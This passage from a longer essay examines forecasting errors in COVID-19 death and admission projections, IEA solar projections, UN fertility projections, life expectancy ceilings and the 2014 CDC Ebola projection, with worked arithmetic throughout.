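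But reopening cannot explain why the projection was failing in April. Changes in behaviour take weeks to affect deaths, and IHME used a delay of 21 days between closures and the peak in deaths. Deaths in late April were already far above the projected curve, and they mostly reflected contacts in early April, when distancing was strict. IHME's explanation on 27 April concerned the shape of the peaks. In its 4 May update, reprinted by WNC Times (2020), IHME again listed longer peaks and slower declines among the reasons for the higher total, along with mobility. IHME revised the death curve and added the transmission model in the same release, so the published totals cannot be used to work out how much each contributed.

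In *Revisiting COVID-19 Model Predictions from April* (2020), the statistician Sharon Lohr compares IHME's 13 April forecast for Arizona with deaths up to early August. She agrees that IHME was wrong to assume a symmetrical curve, since Italy's daily deaths had fallen much more slowly than they had risen. But this made no difference for Arizona, because deaths there had not yet started to decline. IHME had predicted that the state's daily deaths would peak around the beginning of May, and they were still rising in late July.

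Lohr instead blames the assumptions about distancing and about how closely Arizona would resemble other places. Arizona let restaurants reopen on 11 May, almost three weeks earlier than IHME had assumed, and she thinks the modellers had no reason in mid-April to expect that. She also says Arizona might have followed a different path from Europe even with the same distancing.

The condition also became harder to defend over time. By 27 April Georgia, South Carolina and Texas were starting to reopen, but IHME still published a national total that assumed distancing until the end of May. A second projection for early reopening would have made this mismatch clear to readers who saw only the headline number.

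IHME's point about hospitals is stronger. It first developed the model for the University of Washington's own hospitals, which needed to know when demand for beds would be highest, and its forecast of the national peak in deaths was good. IHME's paper *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) also noted that planners would want to prepare for the higher values in the range. In March this was sound advice for the national total too, because the top of the range, 162,106, was just above the eventual count. By 22 April the top had fallen to 123,157, so even planners who used the highest value would have prepared for about 33,000 too few deaths.

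### Predicting a peak before it arrives

Unlike a bell curve, a transmission model does not have to peak, so researchers can use one to examine whether data from a growing epidemic show that a peak is coming. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) did this in *Predictability* with an SIR model in which susceptible people enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a daily rate p, for example because they do essential work or ignore the rules.

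Let R0 be the number of people whom each infected person infects at the start, and g the daily rate at which infected people recover or die. Infections first grow at a rate of g(R0 - 1) per day. Once confinement has taken full effect, the rate is g(R0 × p/(p + q) - 1). If R0 × p/(p + q) is below 1, this rate is negative, so the epidemic peaks and declines. If R0 × p/(p + q) is above 1, infections keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until too few people are left to infect. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend does not prove that a peak will follow.

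The values that Castro and colleagues fitted to Spain show how little separates the two outcomes. With g = 0.021, an R0 of about 20, q = 6.2% a day and p = 0.7% a day, the growth rate falls from 40% to 2.2% a day. The doubling time lengthens from under two days to about a month, but there is no peak. If p were 0.3% instead of 0.7%, the epidemic would peak. (An R0 of 20 is not a realistic measurement for this virus. Castro and colleagues caution that such fitted values absorb whatever a simple model leaves out.)

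A forecast using Spanish data up to 29 March gave a 26% probability that the existing measures would produce a peak. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The low probability was not necessarily a mistake, since it applied to the measures in force before the tightening. With data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, the possible dates for cases to fall below 1,000 still ranged over about three months.

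Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated complete, error-free data from their own model, using parameter values for which confinement fails to stop the growth. When they fitted the model to the growing phase of these data, the possible trajectories still varied widely, and 3% of them wrongly showed the epidemic under control. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Castro and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate the turning point with certainty before it arrives, but they consider forecasts that give probabilities reliable over a short horizon.

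Forecasters made the opposite error in England in the winter of 2021–22, when they overestimated hospital admissions as the Omicron variant displaced Delta. Keeling and Dyson (2024) examine why in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*. England had established models, daily data and nearly two years of practice, so conditions for forecasting were much better than in March 2020.

In an SIR model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

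S0/(rρ + 1) × (rρ - ln(rρ + 1))

where r is the early growth rate, ρ the average infectious period in days and S0 the share of people who are susceptible at the start. Early data reveal r but not the other two. With r = 0.4, ρ = 7 and half the population susceptible, 19% of people are infected at the peak. With an infectious period of 3.5 days and the same growth rate, the figure is 11%. The number of hospital admissions also depends on the share of infections that lead to admission, which is another unknown.

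Keeling and Dyson tested this on simulated epidemics that peaked on day 50. With data up to day 40, they could estimate only the growth rate reliably. They note that perfect data should in theory be enough to estimate every parameter quickly, but even the slight randomness of an epidemic among a million people made this impossible.

Their starting assumptions largely determined the direction of the error. When they fixed the growth rate at its true value and drew the other parameters from their initial assumptions, the median predicted peak was 233% of the true one. Those assumptions put the average share of infections leading to admission too high, and correcting that average lowered the median prediction to 48% of the true peak.

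A detailed model of England was refitted to the data available at five-day intervals. With data up to mid-December and the assumption that Omicron differed from Delta only in its transmission rate, the model projected a peak of more than 20,000 hospital admissions a day, which was far too high, like the 2014 projection of Ebola cases in West Africa. Most projections matched the true peak only with data up to 11 January 2022, and by the middle of that month admissions were clearly falling.

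The overestimate arose partly because people infected with Omicron were about half as likely to be admitted to hospital as those infected with Delta, and were infectious for a somewhat shorter time. England also sped up its booster vaccinations. Keeling and Dyson consider a change in behaviour arguably the most important cause. Around 13 December, the rate at which Omicron was gaining on Delta halved in all seven regions of England, from about 0.4 to 0.2 a day. New government restrictions, more testing and the approach of Christmas may all have contributed, but their effects cannot be separated in the data. Without this change, even Keeling and Dyson's final estimates of Omicron's characteristics imply a peak of about 27,000 admissions a day. The highest English projections did not allow for people becoming more cautious, whereas IHME had expected Americans to remain cautious for longer than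 they did.

Forecasters in England had considered such a change. In projections for the government's scientific advisers on 23 December, the peak ranged from about 1,850 admissions a day under the strictest controls to 13,600 under the weakest, if Omicron was half as severe as Delta. Some of these scenarios came close to the actual peak, but the data available in December were not enough to tell which scenario to believe.

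## Solar power: two decades of flat projections from the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. In edition after edition, its main projection for solar power was that the world would keep installing about as many panels each year as it had just installed. Annual installations then grew, and the next edition projected another flat line from the new, higher level.

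The epidemic forecasters had weeks or a few years to notice their mistakes. The IEA has projected solar power for two decades, with new data each time, so its record also shows whether forecasters correct an error once they have seen it.

Hoekstra, Steinbuch and Verbong (2017), in *Creating Agent-Based Energy Transition Management Models That Can Uncover Profitable Pathways*, plotted the IEA's solar projections from 12 editions, published between 2002 and 2016, against actual yearly installations. Actual installations climb steeply, while every projection stagnates. The energy researcher Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, writes that the IEA raises the starting point of each projection to match the latest data but never seems to adjust the trend after the first year.

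### Flat installations, growing capacity

Analysts measure solar capacity, the power that all installed panels deliver in full sun, in gigawatts (GW). According to Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion*, the main scenario of the 2016 Outlook started from 176 GW in 2014 and added an average of 47.3 GW a year to reach 1,405 GW in 2040. Capacity would grow eightfold, but if the additions were the same every year, the annual growth rate would fall from 27% in the first year to 3.5% in the last.

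The table compares projected additions with what followed. The first four projections are averages over many years, so the ratios are approximate.

| Published | Projected yearly additions | Actual additions | Actual ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | at most 12 GW, to 2024 | 540 GW in 2024 | 45 or more |
| 2015 | 34 GW, to 2040 | 634 GW in 2025 | 18 |
| 2016 | 47 GW, to 2040 | 634 GW in 2025 | 13 |
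| 2017 (joint study) | 45 GW, to 2050 | 634 GW in 2025 | 14 |
| 2025 | about 540 GW, to 2035 | 547 GW expected in 2026 | 1.0 |

The first row comes from a 2015 study by the Energy Watch Group, a long-standing critic of the IEA, and Lappeenranta University of Technology. According to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, the study found that the world had reached 180 GW in January 2015, nine years earlier than the 2010 Outlook projected. Even starting from zero in 2010, reaching 180 GW by 2024 would require adding only 12 GW a year.

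The 2015 edition projected average solar additions of about 34 GW a year, less than the world was already installing. Breyer (2015), in *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?*, compared that average with the 50 GW or more expected for 2015 alone.

The 2017 row is from a study by the IEA and the International Renewable Energy Agency. Hoekstra and colleagues report that it projected linear growth from 228 GW in 2015 to 1,800 GW in 2050. This was much too low. Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026) gives a total of 2,960 GW at the end of 2025, including 690 GW installed that year, as counted by an IEA research programme on solar power. On that count, the world passed 1,800 GW during 2024, 26 years early. Hoekstra and colleagues also say the projection implied a collapse of the solar industry, because factories could already make over 75 GW of panels a year. That claim is too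 strong, since solar manufacturers often have far more capacity than they use, as they did in 2025.

Simple extrapolation from 2015 would have done better, though how much better depends on the growth rate chosen. With 45 GW added each year, the total would have reached about 680 GW in 2025, less than a quarter of the actual figure. Capacity had grown by about 30% in 2015, and continued growth at that rate gives roughly 3,000 GW, which is almost exactly right, though partly by luck. The average growth rate over the previous 26 years was 43.3%, according to the IEA, and ten more years at that rate would have produced 8,300 GW, nearly three times the actual figure.

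Solar deployment has not grown at a steady rate, although *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which uses Hoekstra's chart as an example of growth wrongly expected to end, claims that it grows at the same rate every year. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, reports yearly growth of between 20% and 72% from 1998 to 2010, averaging 38%, while the IEA had predicted 16% to 32%. Over ten years, growth of 19% a year multiplies capacity by almost six, and growth of 38% multiplies it by 25.

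### Why the projections stayed low

Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Creutzig puts the fall in module costs at about 23% for each doubling of installed capacity. As a formula, the cost at capacity x is

c(x) = c0 × (x/x0)^(-0.377)

where c0 is the cost at the starting capacity x0. The exponent follows from the 23%, because 2^(-0.377) = 0.77.

This relationship can make a low forecast look self-consistent. If capacity grows by 19% a year for ten years, it doubles two and a half times and costs fall by 48%. At 38% a year, it doubles more than four and a half times and costs fall by 70%. A modeller who assumes slow growth therefore projects expensive panels, which seem to justify the slow growth. If the model includes no learning at all, projected costs are higher still. Creutzig says many models had represented learning inadequately.

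The IEA also started from costs that were out of date. According to an article in PES, an energy trade magazine, the Outlook put the cost of solar electricity in the United States and Europe at 23 to 24 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2012, two to three times market prices. Hoekstra and colleagues found a similar lag five years later. The IEA expected large solar plants to cost $1 per watt in 2030, but American developers had already reached that price in 2017. Prices had been falling by 19% a year, and at that rate they would reach about seven cents per watt by 2030. Hoekstra and colleagues think that is probably too optimistic, but a slower decline could still bring the price well below $1.

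Another reason for caution was that solar plants all produce at midday, so each new one is worth less unless consumers shift their demand or someone stores the power. Hoekstra and colleagues cite a critic who blames the IEA for assuming too little of this flexibility. In 2016 the IEA added an hourly model of the grid, which Energi og Klima called a huge improvement, and appeared to revise its cost assumptions. Projected additions rose by more than a third in that edition but were still below the roughly 70 GW that analysts expected for 2016.

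Policy probably mattered most in the early years. The main scenario covers policies that governments have adopted or, in some versions, announced. Germany's guaranteed prices for solar power and California's renewable energy quotas increased installations much faster than modellers had anticipated, and the resulting production lowered costs for everyone else. Creutzig adds that models underestimated the costs of competing technologies.

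Nobody outside the IEA can say how much each of these contributed, because its model is proprietary. Hoekstra and colleagues also mention pressure from sponsors and a bias towards the status quo, without evidence for either. Such motives can't be the whole explanation, because Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, also published scenarios that were too low. In those scenarios, published between 2007 and 2010, growth slowed to between 24% and 32% a year.

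### Are scenarios forecasts?

The IEA's standard answer to such criticism is that the Outlook contains several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", as it wrote in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025). Each scenario shows what would follow from certain assumptions. One that assumes governments add no new policies, for example, does not predict what will happen if they do.

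This is a fair description of the method, and it explains part of the record. Government support for solar power mostly grew, so projections that left out future support erred in the same direction, too low. Twelve low projections in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem. They cover overlapping years, so one unexpected boom would make several of them too low.

But missing policies leave much of the error unexplained. If they were the main problem, the IEA's more ambitious scenarios, which assume much stronger climate policy, should have been closer or even too high. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports on a review of the Outlooks since 1993, which found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar growth. Policy assumptions also don't justify using a wrong figure for what panels already cost.

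The IEA's five-year projections are a further test of its forecasting, because governments can change less in five years than in 25. In 2016 it raised its five-year projections for renewable power by 13%. According to pv magazine's *IEA still low balling solar growth says Energy Watch Group*, the new figures still implied that annual solar installations would peak that year. By 2024 the world was installing more than seven times as much solar capacity a year as in 2016.

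Creutzig calls the IEA a key reference for all modellers and says that researchers often use its scenarios to calibrate those prepared for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IEA encourages this to some extent. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* quotes the agency describing its Stated Policies Scenario, the successor to the main scenario of the 2010s, as "the prevailing direction of travel for the energy system". Most readers would take that as a forecast.

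The IEA could have addressed the problem without abandoning its scenarios. Its staff knew each year how far previous editions had missed, and could have published those errors beside the new projection. Repeated revisions in one direction are a warning sign, whether the numbers are called scenarios or forecasts.

### Extrapolating costs with an error range

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way and colleagues (2022) instead extrapolate the cost trends of energy technologies and estimate the error range from how well such extrapolation worked for past technologies. This is a backtest, like the one IHME adopted for its COVID-19 forecasts, but it uses decades of data on many products rather than a few weeks of data on one epidemic.

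A simplified example shows why the range widens with time. Suppose a technology's cost typically departs from its trend by 10% in a year, and each year's departure is independent of the last. Independent errors accumulate with the square root of time, so after ten years the typical departure is about 32% on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.4 either way. A 95% prediction interval would run from roughly half the central forecast to nearly twice it. Readers can use even this wide interval to judge how surprising a given outcome would be, which they cannot do with a set of scenarios that have no probabilities.

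To predict how many panels people will install, a forecaster needs to know not only what they will cost but also how fast buyers respond and what the electricity is worth when the panels produce it. Cost forecasts can also include an assumption of levelling off. Creutzig and colleagues put updated costs into an energy model and found that solar power could supply between 30% and 50% of the world's electricity by 2050, depending on the "floor cost", the level at which they assumed that learning would stop reducing costs.

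### The fall in installations in 2026

Solar installations set another record in 2025, although the counts differ. In April 2026 the IEA reported 605 GW, 12% more than in 2024, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). By November it had raised its figure to 634 GW, and the IEA research programme that counts 2,960 GW in total put 2025 installations at 690 GW.

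Some solar installations never appear in the statistics. Mail & Guardian's *Global energy crisis sharpens Africa's push for electricity access* (2026) cites the IEA's 2026 Outlook, which notes that Africa imported about 26 GW of Chinese solar equipment in 2025 but reported only about 10 GW of installations. Some of the difference was re-exported or is in warehouses. The IEA expects Africa's solar capacity to grow sixfold in a decade, from 39 GW, adding an average of almost 20 GW a year. That is double the installations reported for 2025, but about the same as that year's imports minus re-exports. If most of those panels have already been installed, the IEA is again projecting that annual installations will stay flat.

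Yearly installations are forecast to fall in 2026. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 GW for the year, 14% less than in 2025 and the first decline in more than a decade. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expects 556 GW. Most of the year's data are already available. In China, which accounted for about 60% of the world's installations in 2025, developers added 110.83 GW from January to September, 53.9% less than a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026).

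Total capacity is still rising, but its growth rate has clearly slowed. Adding 547 GW to 2,960 GW is growth of about 18%, compared with 30% in 2025, though these percentages are rough because they mix two counts. For now, the amount added each year is shrinking too.

For 2026, the forecasters who expected more growth were wrong. Early in 2025, BloombergNEF projected 753 GW for 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). It cut this to 649 GW by December 2025, to 584 GW ten months later, and most recently to 556 GW. The constant-growth benchmark, which adds another 12% to 634 GW, would have given 710 GW. The IEA did better. In 2025 it forecast a drop from almost 600 GW that year to just over 500 GW in 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. It got both the direction and the approximate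 size of the change right, so this was more than a flat projection that eventually came true.

The main cause was a change in Chinese policy. Since 2025, new solar plants in China have had to compete for revenue instead of receiving fixed payments. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) also describes a midday oversupply of electricity that began in Asia and now affects Brazil and many European countries. The analytics firm GlobalData, quoted in pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026), blames policy changes in a few large markets, including the United States, and sees no weakening in solar's fundamentals. BloombergNEF thinks that several large markets are reaching saturation and that operators must switch plants off for more hours.

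These two explanations are hard to separate. Fixed payments had protected Chinese developers from low midday prices, which solar plants were helping to push down. When the payments ended, developers had to account for a limit that already existed. Cheap panels did not prevent the fall. More than 90% of China's major solar manufacturers reported losses in 2026, according to Business Today's *India saved $100 billion on fossil fuel imports in last 15 years*.

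The IEA's newest forecast is again roughly flat, with annual solar installations recovering from 2027 to reach 632 GW in 2030, compared with 634 GW in 2025. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency expects about 3,600 GW of new capacity over 2026 to 2031, or 600 GW a year. Total capacity would more than double, while its growth rate would fall to around 10% a year. According to the 2026 Outlook projections described in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), this is enough for solar panels to generate more electricity than coal by 2035 if governments carry out their announced policies.

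The flat projection has better support than it did in 2015. Installations have fallen, saturation offers an identifiable reason, and BloombergNEF independently forecasts a similar 658 GW for 2030. But the saturation could ease. Solar power supplied only a little over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, so the saturation is mostly limited to midday hours, and batteries can move midday power into the evening. Battery installations grew by 40% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Whether solar installations stay flat to 2030 therefore depends partly on how long battery growth lasts.

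## Birth rates and life expectancy: trends expected to stop

Birth rates and life expectancy change much more slowly than solar capacity, and roughly in straight lines. In many countries the birth rate has dropped by a similar amount each year, while life expectancy in the world's longest-lived country rose by about three months a year for 160 years. The simple benchmark forecast for such a trend is the same change every year. For decades, forecasters kept expecting both lines to bend and were mostly wrong. More recently, South Korea's birth rate has started to rise, and there is evidence that gains in life expectancy have slowed.

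### How the United Nations projects low birth rates

Demographers usually measure birth rates by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if she gave birth at this year's rate for each age. Without migration, a country with low mortality needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its population stable.

The United Nations updates its population projections for every country every few years. According to its *World Population Prospects 2024*, the fertility projections rest on the theory that countries move from high fertility, through a long decline, to low fertility. During the decline, the model bases each year's fall on the current fertility rate. The fall is usually fastest early on and slows as the rate approaches 2.1 births per woman, so the projection flattens even if the actual decline has been steady.

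A country enters the low phase once its rate, averaged over five-year periods, has dropped below 2 and then risen twice in a row. From then on the UN uses an autoregressive model, which pulls the rate towards a long-run level:

f(t+1) = μ + ρ(f(t) - μ) + random error

Here f is the fertility rate, μ is the country's long-run level, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly f approaches μ. Suppose μ is 1.62, ρ is 0.9 and the current rate is 1.30. The model then predicts 1.33 next year and 1.51 in ten years. It predicts a rise for any country below its long-run level, even if the country's rate has been falling.

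The UN estimates these long-run levels partly from countries that have already recovered from low fertility. *World Population Prospects 2019* lists 40 of them, up from 25 in the 2012 revision. South Korea was not on the list, because its rate had never recovered. Leaving out such countries can bias the estimates toward recovery. The UN acknowledges that not every country recovers, and it projects continued low fertility in the near future for countries with no sign of an increase.

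For a country whose birth rate is still falling, the UN simulates 2,000 possible paths, which stop falling at different times and levels, and publishes their average. An early recovery in just some of these paths raises the average.

The UN's assumed long-run fertility level has come down. PRB, an American population research organisation, reported that the UN was lowering it from 2.1 to 1.9 children per woman for most less developed countries in the projections due in 2003. The UN assumed 1.85 up to the 2010 revision. In the 2024 revision the average is 1.62, with a 95% range of 1.33 to 1.85. Like the IEA with solar power, the UN updated the level but still expected the trend to flatten.

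### Projections for South Korea, Finland and Colombia

The blog post *Whiff After Whiff* (Do the Math, 2024) compares successive UN fertility projections with what happened. South Korea's fertility rate fell from 1.22 births per woman in 2010 to 0.91 in 2019. The UN revisions of 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2017 all projected a rise, and the 2019 revision was the first to project a small further fall before the recovery. Assuming no change from 2010 would have given a rate 34% too high for 2019 and 69% too high for 2023, when the actual rate was 0.72, and the UN's rising projections were even further off.

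Finland's rate fell from 1.86 to 1.36 over the same nine years, and the UN again expected a recovery in each forecast. Finland is on the UN's list of recovered countries because its rate had risen before this fall. In 2019 UN staff noticed that the model's projections for Finland and four other countries turned upwards immediately after a recent decline. They adjusted the projections for the next ten years to smooth the transition but kept the expected increase.

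These examples make the UN's overall record look worse than it is. The six countries in the blog post were picked because they had the largest percentage falls between 2010 and 2019, and almost any method would have done badly on them. The post also includes projections that were too high for India, China, the United States and Italy, which were not picked that way. But a commenter on the post, citing their own paper, says that in most of the countries where future births will be concentrated, fertility fell less than the UN expected.

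Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the world total. Our World in Data, a statistics website, finds that most of the UN's past projections of world population were close to the final figures. Total population also changes slowly, since most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born. Projections for 2100 depend much more on fertility. The UN (2024) now expects about 10.2 billion people in 2100, 700 million fewer than it expected a decade earlier. Its projection had first risen, to 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition.

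Colombia is a more recent test. Its fertility rate was 1.01 in 2025, according to a study by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick described in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. The bottom of the UN's range for long-run levels is 1.33. This does not prove the range wrong, because a country can fall below its long-run level and recover, but Colombia's rate would have to rise by nearly a third to reach it.

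The UN expects world population to peak at 10.29 billion in 2084. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056 if current trends continue. They also find that the average country has lost about 0.062 births per woman each year. At that pace, Colombia would reach zero births per woman in 16 years, so its decline must slow fairly soon. As with an S-curve, it is uncertain exactly when that will happen and at what level the birth rate will settle.

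### The turn in South Korea

South Korea's fertility rate rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025. It reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, 0.09 higher than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The country recorded 218,896 births from January to September, 14.3% more than in the same months of 2025.

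The table compares the actual rate with a straight line through the 2010 and 2019 values, with the national forecast of December 2023, and with the government's optimistic case.

| Year | Actual | Straight line | 2023 forecast | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 | – |
| 2024 | 0.75 | 0.74 | – | – |
| 2025 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 2026 | about 0.9 if the rise continues | 0.67 | – | 0.80 |

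The straight line was slightly too high in 2023 and almost exact in 2024. By 2026 it is likely to be about a quarter too low.

South Korea's own statisticians had come close to predicting the turn in the fertility rate. In 2021 they expected it to reach a low of 0.70 in 2024 and then rise, according to The Japan Times (2023). The actual low was 0.72, in 2023. But that same year, after two more years of decline, they postponed the recovery and predicted a rate of 0.65 for 2025. They still expected the rate to recover to 1.08 by 2072, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*.

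The 2021 forecast may have been lucky, of course. Forecasters who predict a recovery in every edition will be right at some point.

The statistics ministry attributes the increase in births to more marriages, more people in their thirties and more positive attitudes to having children. Having more women in their thirties increases births but does not in itself raise the total fertility rate, which is calculated from the birth rate at each age. The change in population therefore cannot explain most of the rise in the fertility rate. Marriages rose by 14.8% in 2024 and 8.1% in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again* (2026), and births tend to follow one or two years later.

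The timing of births may matter too. When women postpone having children, the total fertility rate drops while the postponement continues, even if each woman eventually has as many children as before. If the average age at birth rises by 0.1 years every year, about a tenth of each year's births move to later years. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) gives mothers' average age at birth as 33.8, up 0.2 in a year. By this rough calculation, postponement was still lowering the rate by a fifth in 2025, and without it the rate would have been about 1.0 instead of 0.80.

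The figures by age fit this explanation. Between 2020 and 2025, births per 1,000 women fell from 30.6 to 21.2 at ages 25 to 29 and from 78.9 to 73.1 at ages 30 to 34. At ages 35 to 39 they rose from 42.3 to 52.1. Some of the new births are probably ones that couples had put off. Such a rebound can end once the delayed births have taken place, and it would not by itself bring South Korea close to the UN's average long-run level of 1.62.

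Marriages were down 11.7% in September 2026, the second monthly fall in a row. The ministry blames a holiday and a new payment for newlyweds, which starts next year and gives couples a reason to wait. If the ministry is right, marriages should jump early in 2027.

### Record life expectancy and its broken ceilings

For most of the twentieth century, forecasters expected life expectancy to stop rising. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, looked at the highest national life expectancy in each year. For women, it had risen by three months a year for 160 years, or about 40 years in total. For men, the rise was equally steady at just under three months a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*.

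Oeppen and Vaupel also collected the limits on life expectancy that experts had published. On average, record life expectancy passed these limits within five years of publication, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*. In 1928 Louis Dublin put the maximum below 65, but life expectancy in New Zealand was already higher than his figure.

Some experts had predicted slower gains rather than a fixed ceiling. Vaupel also rejected that forecast and told the Los Angeles Times that the record had been "so linear it's likely to continue".

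The demographer John Wilmoth, in Scientific American's *Pushing Life's Limits*, disputed the common belief that nobody can live beyond 115 or 120. Even if that limit on individual lifespan were real, an average life expectancy of 85 could still rise.

### Evidence that gains are slowing

Record life expectancy can keep rising even as gains slow in individual countries, because another country can overtake the leader when its gains slow. The record shows the highest national life expectancy each year, but not how fast life expectancy is rising in any particular population.

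In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues tracked the same ten populations from 1990 to 2019, those of the eight longest-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall. They also estimated that survival to age 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men unless medicine can slow ageing itself. Their data are good evidence of the slowdown, but their estimate of survival to 100 depends on an argument about future death rates.

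An earlier critique, *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, questioned whether record life expectancy rises in a straight line. It argues that the pace varied with the main source of progress, with slower gains from treating heart disease than from fighting infections. The UN partly agrees, and its projections treat the long rise in the record as approximately linear but slower since the 1960s, when women's life expectancy in the leading countries began to exceed 75.

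In *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* (2021), Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher nevertheless maintained that the trend of almost 2.5 years per decade had continued to the present. Recent changes have little effect on an average over such a long period. If life expectancy rose by 2.5 years per decade for 160 years and then by half as much for 20 years, the average over the whole period would still be 2.36 years per decade.

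There is a mathematical reason to expect slower gains in life expectancy. Saving an 80-year-old adds only a few years of life, compared with a whole lifetime for a baby, and few babies now die in some countries. If three babies in 1,000 die and the rest live to 83 on average, preventing all of those deaths would raise life expectancy by only 0.25 years. A country could make that gain only once, and it equals a single year's rise under the old trend.

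Further gains have to come mostly from lower death rates among older people. Adult death rates roughly double with every seven years of age, so halving them at every age adds about seven years of life. To gain 2.5 years per decade, a country must cut death rates by about 22% every decade. Life expectancy will keep rising in a straight line if death rates keep falling by a constant percentage, but they have to keep falling at ages where progress has historically been harder.

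In 2025, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas published cohort forecasts that also indicate a slowdown. Ordinary life expectancy uses the death rates of a single year, whereas a cohort forecast follows people born in the same year and predicts when those still alive will die. For people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries, the forecast gains in life expectancy from one birth year to the next were 37% to 52% smaller than for those born between 1900 and 1938, depending on the method. None of these birth years is forecast to reach an average lifespan of 100.

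Most of these people are still alive, so their average age at death is a forecast, and a breakthrough against ageing could make it too low. But more than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which have already happened and so aren't subject to forecasting error.

### What makes a ceiling credible

Record life expectancy rises by a quarter of a year per year, or only 1.25 years in five years. The published ceilings must therefore have been, on average, no more than about a year above the record when they were published, and some were already below it. Whatever the reasons given for them, these ceilings contained little information beyond the latest record.

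One way to check an estimated limit is to apply the same method to data from 20 years earlier. If the estimate moves with the trend, the method is measuring the present level rather than a limit. The UN's long-run fertility level has this weakness, since it fell from 2.1 to 1.62 as birth rates fell. Estimates of how much life expectancy a country can still gain by preventing infant deaths avoid this problem, because the maximum gain follows from how many babies still die.

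A limit based on causes should also state what would invalidate it. Olshansky and colleagues make an exception for slower ageing, so a treatment that slowed ageing would be a reason to abandon their estimate. South Korea's fertility rate depends on how many children couples want and what stops them from having that many. In a 2024 government survey, the average ideal was 1.89 children, more than twice the actual rate. A forecaster who used that ideal as the long-run level would also need evidence that housing costs, working hours or whatever else keeps families small would change.

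## Where flattening was the better assumption

Some forecasts have failed because they extended growth that was about to stop. The best-known recent example is a 2014 projection of Ebola cases in West Africa.

### Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone

By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 Ebola cases between them, and the total was doubling about every 20 days. On 26 September CDC, the US agency that had also projected AIDS cases, published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014). The paper projected that, if nothing changed, the two countries would have reported 8,000 cases by the end of September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. With an allowance for unreported cases, these figures rose to 21,000 and 1.4 million.

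Meltzer and colleagues assumed that the true number of cases was 2.5 times the reported number, to allow for underreporting. They calculated this factor by comparing their model's estimate of the hospital beds in use on 28 August with experts' estimates of the actual number. The figure was rough but plausible. According to *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*, the World Health Organization thought in late August that there were two to four times as many cases as had been reported.

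The assumption about the response mattered far more. The model divides patients into three groups. A patient at home without effective isolation infects 0.3 people a day, a patient at home or in the community with precautions such as safe burial infects 0.03, and a patient in a treatment unit infects 0.02. Patients are infectious for six days, so they infect 1.8, 0.18 and 0.12 people in total. The scenarios for Liberia start with 10% of patients in treatment units and 8% at home with precautions, which gives an average of

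0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 = 1.50

and the epidemic grows. With 25% in treatment units and 45% at home with precautions, the average is 0.65 and the epidemic shrinks about as fast as it had grown. By this arithmetic, growth stops once about half of all patients are in either kind of isolation.

The 1.4 million figure came from holding these shares constant. The only other limit on growth in the model was the size of the population, 4.3 million in Liberia, and it hardly slowed the projected growth until 40% to 50% of people had caught the virus. The real epidemic in Liberia stopped growing when well under 1% of the population had been infected.

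CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) checked the projection against reported cases. By 27 December, Liberia had reported 8,012 cases, compared with about 226,000 projected. In Sierra Leone, however, the projection was too low, at 7,600 cases compared with 9,409 reported. The overestimate therefore came entirely from Liberia, where cases had been doubling every 15 to 20 days.

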